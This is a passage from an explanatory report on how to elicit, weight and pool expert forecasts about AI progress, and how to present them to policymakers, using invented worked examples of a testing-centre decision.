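1. **Seed questions.** The experts give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each of a set of seed questions from their own field. Some of the answers may become known only after the experts respond.
2. **Calibration score.** With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should on average see one true answer fall below the 5% quantile, nine between it and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above that. The organisers compare the actual counts with these using a statistical test. The score is the test's *p*-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
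3. **Information score.** This rewards narrow ranges. The organisers measure how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over all plausible values.
4. **Weights.** They multiply the two scores, give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scale the rest to add up to 1.
5. **Pooling.** They take the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions for the real questions.

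To test calibration, the organisers add up count × ln(count/expected count) over the four intervals, double the total, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. To get the information score, they add up *s* × ln(*s*/*r*), where *s* is the probability in an interval and *r* is the interval's share of the whole scale.

In this invented example, three experts each answered 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One was cautious and typically gave a range of 20 to 80, and the other two gave 40 to 60.

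| | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Bold | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 39% |
| Reckless | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0002 | below 0.1% |

Calibration scores vary by a factor of thousands here and information scores by a factor of five, so the method gives badly calibrated experts almost no weight and uses information scores mainly to distinguish among the rest. If the seed questions gave the laboratory group a total weight of 0.7, the pooled forecast on the scaling question would be 24%.

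### Does performance weighting work?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006 that used the method, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of seed questions, about 13 each. The easiest way to test the weights is on the same seed questions that produced them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights on this test in 32 of 33 studies. The test is weak because the organisers have already seen which experts did well on those questions.

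In cross-validation, researchers instead calculate weights from some of the seed questions and score the pooled forecast on the others. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts by other researchers. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. This method puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight in the forecast for that question.

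Later tests held back groups of questions. Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. The performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, but they were worse calibrated, with a calibration score about 75% of the equal-weight score. An official who mainly wants to avoid surprises could therefore prefer equal weights.

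Caution is also warranted because the researchers judged the winner by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets the weights, and because Cooke helped write the analysis. Cross-validation shows only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions, not to the question the official asked. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Busy lab staff would have to answer at least a dozen extra questions before answering the official's question.

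### Seed questions for AI

The obvious seed questions for a panel on AI have different weaknesses.

| Seed question | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The best score on a benchmark three months from now | Staff who have used an unreleased model may know the answer |
| Growth in the computing power of the largest training runs over a past period | Specialists may remember the published estimate, and the true figure is often secret |
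| The number of days until a company releases its next model | The company's own staff may know, and the date depends on business decisions |
| How many firms will use AI for a given task by the end of the year | Surveys measure use in different ways and publish late |

The first three could reward access to information more than judgment. Someone at a lab who knows its next benchmark score will give a narrow, correct range and earn a high weight. That weight would also apply to the scaling question, where the same knowledge helps much less, and the XPT gives no reason to expect that short-run accuracy shows whose long-run view is right.

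The calibration test also treats 20 questions as 20 independent pieces of evidence, but related AI questions are not independent. If they are all about benchmark scores and AI improves unexpectedly fast that year, ten of the true answers might fall above an honest expert's 95% quantiles. The expert would then get almost no weight because of effectively one surprise.

Organisers can reduce both problems by mixing benchmark results with questions on revenue, adoption, prices and regulation, and by excluding people from questions about their own employer. They should also calculate weights separately for each type of question. Suppose the laboratories received a weight of 0.7 based on benchmark questions and 0.3 based on adoption questions. The pooled forecast would be 24% with the first weight and 14% with the second. With no good reason to prefer either, the organisers could weight the groups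 equally.

### Weights without resolved questions

Organisers who can't wait for answers can look for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort these signs into five types, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- past accuracy
- agreement with other forecasters
- behaviour, such as how often people update their forecasts
- results on tests of reasoning and personality
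- expertise, such as qualifications and publications

Governments tend to choose advisers by the last of these.

Organisers can easily score how closely forecasters agree with their peers by measuring the squared distance between each person's forecast and the average of all forecasts, but this favours the majority. If 80 laboratory staff forecast 32% and 120 academics forecast 6%, the overall average is 16.4%. The laboratory staff are 15.6 points away and the academics 10.4, so the academics' penalty is less than half as large, purely because there are more of them. Organisers who use this method should compare people only with members of their own group. The scores can then flag someone who misread the question, but they don't show which group to trust.

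Forecasters' written reasons may also be a sign of skill. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 explanations for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complex situation. They then compared several signs of skill with forecasters' accuracy over a full season of the tournament.

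| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Making small updates instead of large ones | 0.57 |
| Quality of written reasons | 0.55 |
| Length of written reasons | 0.30 |

Pooling only the forecasts of people with the best past accuracy or the best reasons improved the combined forecast, especially when the researchers used the arithmetic mean. The median was harder to improve because it already ignores outliers. The scores were more useful for identifying poor forecasters than for identifying the best. Human readers judged the same explanations less reliably and gave too much credit to long ones.

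Scoring forecasts by their written reasons looks useful for a panel that has no track record, but it could be unfair to laboratory staff. They may have to leave out confidential facts, so a forecast based on strong evidence could come with a thin explanation. The scoring system was also trained on geopolitical questions that closed within months. For the scaling question, organisers could use it to decide which answers to follow up on, but shouldn't let it set the weights.

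### How pooling changed ESPAI's dates

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then took the arithmetic mean of the resulting probabilities for each year to get their published dates. In December 2024, AI Impacts announced a reanalysis of the 2023 data in which Adamczewski questioned most of these choices.

The gamma curves often fitted badly because they have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, more flexible curves that matched every answer produced nearly the same pooled result.

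The choice between mean and median mattered more. If a quarter of respondents think something will almost certainly never happen, the mean can't rise much above 75% in any year, however sure everyone else is. This is why the original method didn't give an 80% chance of all occupations being automated until 2843. Adamczewski used the median instead, and he merged the question about all tasks with the one about all occupations, giving each equal weight.

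| Questions and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original paper gives 2116, not 2110, for the 50% date on occupations.

The best-known date moved from 2047 to 2073, mostly because Adamczewski merged the two questions. When he kept them apart, his method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the original. Using the median mainly made the 80% date earlier. He merged the questions because readers were ignoring one of them. Of seven articles that cited a date from the survey, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks. That is a real problem, but 2073 is a compromise between two questions that respondents may have understood differently.

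Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same answer whether he pools probabilities or years. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled forecast is also zero. Organisers can cap extreme answers, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. On these data, the arithmetic mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that treats answers below 10% as 10% and answers above 90% as 90%.

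### When not to pool

A pooled forecast sometimes matches nobody's view. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The mean falls between them, where there are few respondents. The median could jump from one cluster to the other if a few respondents changed their answers. Organisers should plot the individual answers before choosing a rule. If they see two clusters, they should report a figure for each and the number of respondents in it.

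If an official still needs one distribution of dates, averaging the probabilities is better for planning than averaging the years, because it keeps both the early and late possibilities visible. In the earlier example of a group split between about 2031 and about 2050, averaging the years gives 2040, which neither half expected. If each half is sure of its date to within a few years, averaging the probabilities gives a 25% chance by 2031, about 50% throughout the late 2030s and early 2040s, and 75% by 2050.

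Pooling also fails when groups answered different questions. If some academics ignored the organisers' list and counted teams of AI agents as a new approach, their 6% would partly reflect a different definition, and averaging it with the laboratories' 32% would not give the probability of any event. Organisers can check for this by asking every panelist to classify two or three example systems under Part B. Anyone whose classifications don't match the list should answer again before the organisers pool the forecasts.

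## Reporting the result to policymakers

An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs a probability to compare with a threshold. If the precaution costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 5 units, it is worth paying for when the chance of the loss is above 20%. The official also needs to know how far apart the experts are and which events would change their answers. A forecast of 19% that every expert shares calls for a different plan from a 19% that averages one group's 32% and another's 6%. In the second case at least one group is badly wrong, and the official may be able to find out which.

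Sarma and colleagues add that officials who accept the same forecast can reasonably make different choices, because they have different aims, budgets and attitudes to risk. An agency that would lose 10 units instead of 5 should act once the probability reaches 10%. The organisers therefore need to know about the decision before they write the question.

### Writing the question with the official

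In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a new forecasting programme for US intelligence and recommends that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions. Earlier tournaments run for the intelligence agencies favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, even when this made them less relevant to policy.

Suppose an official asks whether scaling current approaches is enough. The organisers could reply with some questions of their own:

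- **What could the government do, and when must it start?** A testing centre that takes a year to build has to start by the end of 2029 to be ready for a system that arrives at the end of 2030.
- **Which outcomes would make you glad you had acted?** The organisers can try awkward cases, such as a system that passes in every occupation but two, or one that arrives in March 2031. If the official would still be glad, the criteria are too tight.
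- **What does the precaution cost, and what would it save?** These figures give the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and nearly every expert answers below 5%, there is no need to spend money on refining the forecast.
- **Would the precaution change the chance of the event?** If so, the experts should give one forecast with it and one without it. FAS uses this comparison to estimate how much a research grant adds.

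The official's answers may show that they need a different forecast. Someone planning to retrain office workers doesn't need to know how developers built the system, so the relevant forecast is Part A alone. The invented figures for Part A, 40% and 15%, average 27.5%, compared with 19% for the full scaling question. If the threshold for acting is 20%, an official who used the full question would reject a worthwhile programme. Part B matters only when the precaution works on some kinds of system and not others, as with a testing centre whose methods rely on reading a model's chain of thought.

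FAS also reports that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis failed largely because of internal politics. It wants forecasts to supplement the regular briefings rather than replace them, and it wants a later review of whether the forecasts influenced any decision.

### How official bodies describe disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two separate scales for uncertainty. Confidence, which is not a probability, runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. Likelihood gives a range of probabilities, where "likely" means 66% to 100%, "unlikely" means 0 to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%. Authors should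 use the likelihood scale only when their confidence is high. If the evidence is thin and the experts disagree, they use neither scale and write "limited evidence, low agreement".

Under these rules the scaling question would probably get that phrase and no number. Using the likelihood scale anyway would label both the laboratories' 32% and the academics' 6% "unlikely", although the precaution is worth taking at 32% and not at 6%. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a numerical range to these words when there is enough information for one.

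Their advice on procedure is easier to borrow. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before any group discussion, as in IDEA. They also ask for a "traceable account" of the evidence and judgment behind each finding, and for information on unlikely but serious outcomes. The last request addressed a gap in the IPCC's fourth assessment, which left out estimates of rapid ice-sheet flow, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the IPCC's vocabulary. Those estimates matter to anyone deciding how high to build a levee.

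People who dislike a finding can also use a fixed vocabulary to contest it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence. At the 2021 meeting, the Saudi delegation objected to "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. *Uncertainty* describes such objections as a way to slow the proceedings. This is a good reason for an AI panel to let officials help write the question but give them no part in the answers.

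Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC has not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, although critics find the distinctions between its scales unclear. Khanna and Mastrandrea say that confidence levels often come from IPCC authors' judgment instead of a process that others could repeat.

Regulators that elicit numbers must decide what to do with the spread. When the European Food Safety Authority averages its experts' answers, disagreement appears only as wider uncertainty in the result. For earthquake hazards at nuclear sites, US regulators use guidance, first published in 1997, that aims to capture the "center, body, and range" of informed technical opinion. Analysts report percentiles as well as a mean, and they weight competing models, so a minority view stays in the calculation with a weight that readers can see and question.

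The equivalent document for AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is less precise. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for 2030, from a plateau near current abilities to systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible and report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can rein in. This is honest, but an official can't tell from it whether the chance of loss of control is above 20%.

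The same report does better when it gives figures by group. Researchers asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% when assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but the report doesn't specify which group this was.

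The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from 40 scientists whose mandate includes recording disagreements. Its disclaimer claims "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this which points are disputed or how many members dispute them.

### The case against a single probability

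Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability is a poor way to express this kind of uncertainty. He asks readers to imagine a die on which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone who wants to know the chance of rolling a star could give several answers:

- One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
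- Two sides certainly don't, so up to 4/6 is possible. He calls this Plausibility.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the die, not from the randomness of the roll. Lohn thinks ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophe, and that a single probability doesn't show it. He would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He treats whatever the two answers leave over as ignorance. In his scheme, probability is the evidence for the event divided by the total evidence for and against it.

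On the scaling question, the answers might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| | Laboratory group | Academic group |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for (Belief) | 24% | 3% |
| Evidence against | 51% | 47% |
| Ignorance | 25% | 50% |
| Probability | 32% | 6% |
| Plausibility (evidence for + ignorance) | 49% | 53% |

The academics have less evidence against the event than the laboratories do, and say they don't know much either way, but an official who saw only the 6% might conclude that they had almost ruled it out. Lohn makes a similar point about the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study of AI catastrophe. The two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of 250, but both could have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell whether this was the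 case.

The scheme can give very different results depending on the formulas used. Someone who reports 0.1% evidence for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance gets a probability of 25% under Lohn's formula, but about 50% under another common method, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. The rules for combining experts also give different results. For two independent experts who give 15% and 20% with no ignorance, one rule gives a single answer of about 4%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that analysts have more practice with probabilities.

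The main reply to Lohn is that decisions imply probabilities even when no one states them. An official who refuses to pay $1 to avert a $5 loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 20%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also hold that sound decisions depend on knowing the possible consequences and their probabilities.

A decision rule that seems to avoid probabilities can still rely on one that the official hasn't noticed or defended. An example is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 5. Paying for it wastes 1 unit if nothing happens, while not paying costs 4 units more than necessary if the loss occurs, so an official following the rule would pay. The same rule would approve any precaution that costs less than half the loss, which is what someone who believed the chance of the loss was 50% would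 do.

However, a choice shows only which side of the threshold the official is on. Lohn's extra questions help show how easily new evidence could move them to the other side. In the table, the laboratories' range from Belief to Plausibility is entirely above 20%, while the academics' range runs from far below it to far above. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, so officials can use the probability to decide and the extra answers to judge whether more research is worth paying for.

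### Working through one decision

Suppose the precaution is the testing centre, which works only on systems built by current approaches. It costs 1 and averts a loss of 5 if such a system arrives by the end of 2030, so the expected gain from paying for it is five times the probability of that arrival, minus 1.

| Forecast used | Probability | Expected gain from paying now |
|---|---|---|
| Academics only | 6% | −0.70 |
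| Arithmetic mean | 19% | −0.05 |
| Weighted mean, 0.7 for laboratories | 24% | +0.20 |
| Laboratories only | 32% | +0.60 |

The answer is no under the arithmetic mean and yes under the weighted mean, but the gains are close to zero either way, so the choice of pooling rule matters far less than which group of experts is right.

The official could also wait to see whether AI can reliably complete week-long software projects by the end of 2028. In the earlier invented example, the laboratories gave this a 60% chance and the academics 20%. If it happens, their forecasts for Part A become 55% and 45%. If their views on Part B stay the same, the laboratories' forecast that both the software milestone and the qualifying system will arrive is 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 26.4%, and the academics' is 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 3.6%.

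Suppose the official orders the centre in January 2029 only if AI has reached the milestone, and it then costs 1.2 because the builders have to hurry. With equal weights, there is a 15% chance of needing the centre after the milestone and a 40% chance of paying for it, so the expected gain is 5 × 0.15 − 1.2 × 0.40 = 0.27.

| | Equal weights | 0.7 for laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | −0.05 | +0.20 |
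| Never pay | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and pay only after the milestone | +0.27 | +0.40 |

Waiting is the best choice under both pooling rules unless the late centre costs more than about 1.6. The calculation leaves out the risk that a system arrives before the builders finish, so an official who thinks this likely should pay sooner.

A one-page briefing should therefore lead with neither 19% nor 24%. It could say this:

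- **Decision:** whether to spend 1 unit on a testing centre that would avert a loss of 5. It is worth paying for if the chance of a qualifying system built by current approaches by the end of 2030 is above 20%.
- **Forecast:** 80 laboratory staff gave 32% and 120 academics gave 6%, in March 2027. Combined figures fall on both sides of 20%, depending on the method.
- **Why they differ:** slightly more than half the gap is about how capable AI will be by 2030. The rest is about whether today's methods will be enough.
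- **What would change the forecast:** whether AI can reliably complete week-long software projects by the end of 2028. If it can, the groups would move to 44% and 18%. If it can't, they would move to 14% and 3%, and the centre would not be worth building.
- **Main weakness:** asking for years instead of probabilities moved the forecasts for Part A by 8 to 10 points.
- **Advice:** draw up the plans now, and decide in January 2029, or earlier if AI reaches the milestone sooner.

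### How reports mislead

The most common mistake is to report a number without the question that was asked. Journalists did this with the 76% figure from the AAAI survey, and LEAP's organisers had to correct a report that presented a forecast share of votes as a probability.

Specialists also misreport expert forecasts. The United Nations report, citing what appears to be the survey by Karger and colleagues, attributes to AI a contribution of about 1.2% a year to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by 2030. But a footnote to the same passage gives 1.2% as the economists' forecast for all growth in total factor productivity, including growth from causes other than AI. The footnote also describes the debate as being about "how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". In fact, the economists disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance, but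 this had little effect on their growth forecasts.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues describes ESPAI's date for the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked only about capability. An official who read the report might conclude that slow adoption explains the 69-year gap between that date and the survey's date for tasks.

Mean and median are also easy to confuse. If five experts put a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 41%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10%. "Experts put the risk at 10%" matches none of their forecasts, while "the typical expert says 2%" leaves out the one who is very worried. The choice between mean and median also matters when the forecasts have to add up.

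| | Slow progress | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second expert | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Third expert | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Mean | 30% | 33% | 37% | 100% |

For a set of scenarios, organisers should report the mean probability of each, because an official who multiplies each median by a cost will leave out a fifth of the probability. For a single risk or date, they can report both the mean and the median and label each.

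Reports also stay in use after they are out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and that tasks lasting several hours could follow by 2027 if the trend continued. METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026, an increase that should have taken about a year and a half at the report's doubling time of seven months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to cite ESPAI's 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts, though its answers were more than two years old.

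### How often to update

Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. The UN panel plans short briefs on pressing topics between its annual reports, and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Topical briefs help, but they don't tell an official whether a particular forecast has changed. For the scaling question, a reasonable schedule would be:

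- **Every three months,** the panel answers the main question and the cruxes again, in the same words and format. This takes about 20 minutes, so for 240 people at $100 an hour it costs $8,000.
- **Once a year,** the organisers run the full exercise with discussion, which costs about $96,000 in fees. If they need to change the wording, they give half the panel the old version so that they can separate a change of mind from a change of question.
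- **Within 30 days of a named event,** they ask again. The list could include AI completing week-long software projects, and a leading laboratory adopting a method that the list of current approaches doesn't cover.

Every published figure should show the date the experts answered, which may be long before publication, and an expiry date six months after they answered. Once a figure expires, the organisers should mark it as out of date but leave it online, so that people can still measure how the forecasts change.

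A forecast close to the threshold can also cross it by chance when it is updated often. With 200 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a forecast of 19% could rise above a 20% threshold and fall back without any new information. The official and the organisers should agree beforehand to reopen the decision only if the average moves by at least 5 points or one of the named events happens.
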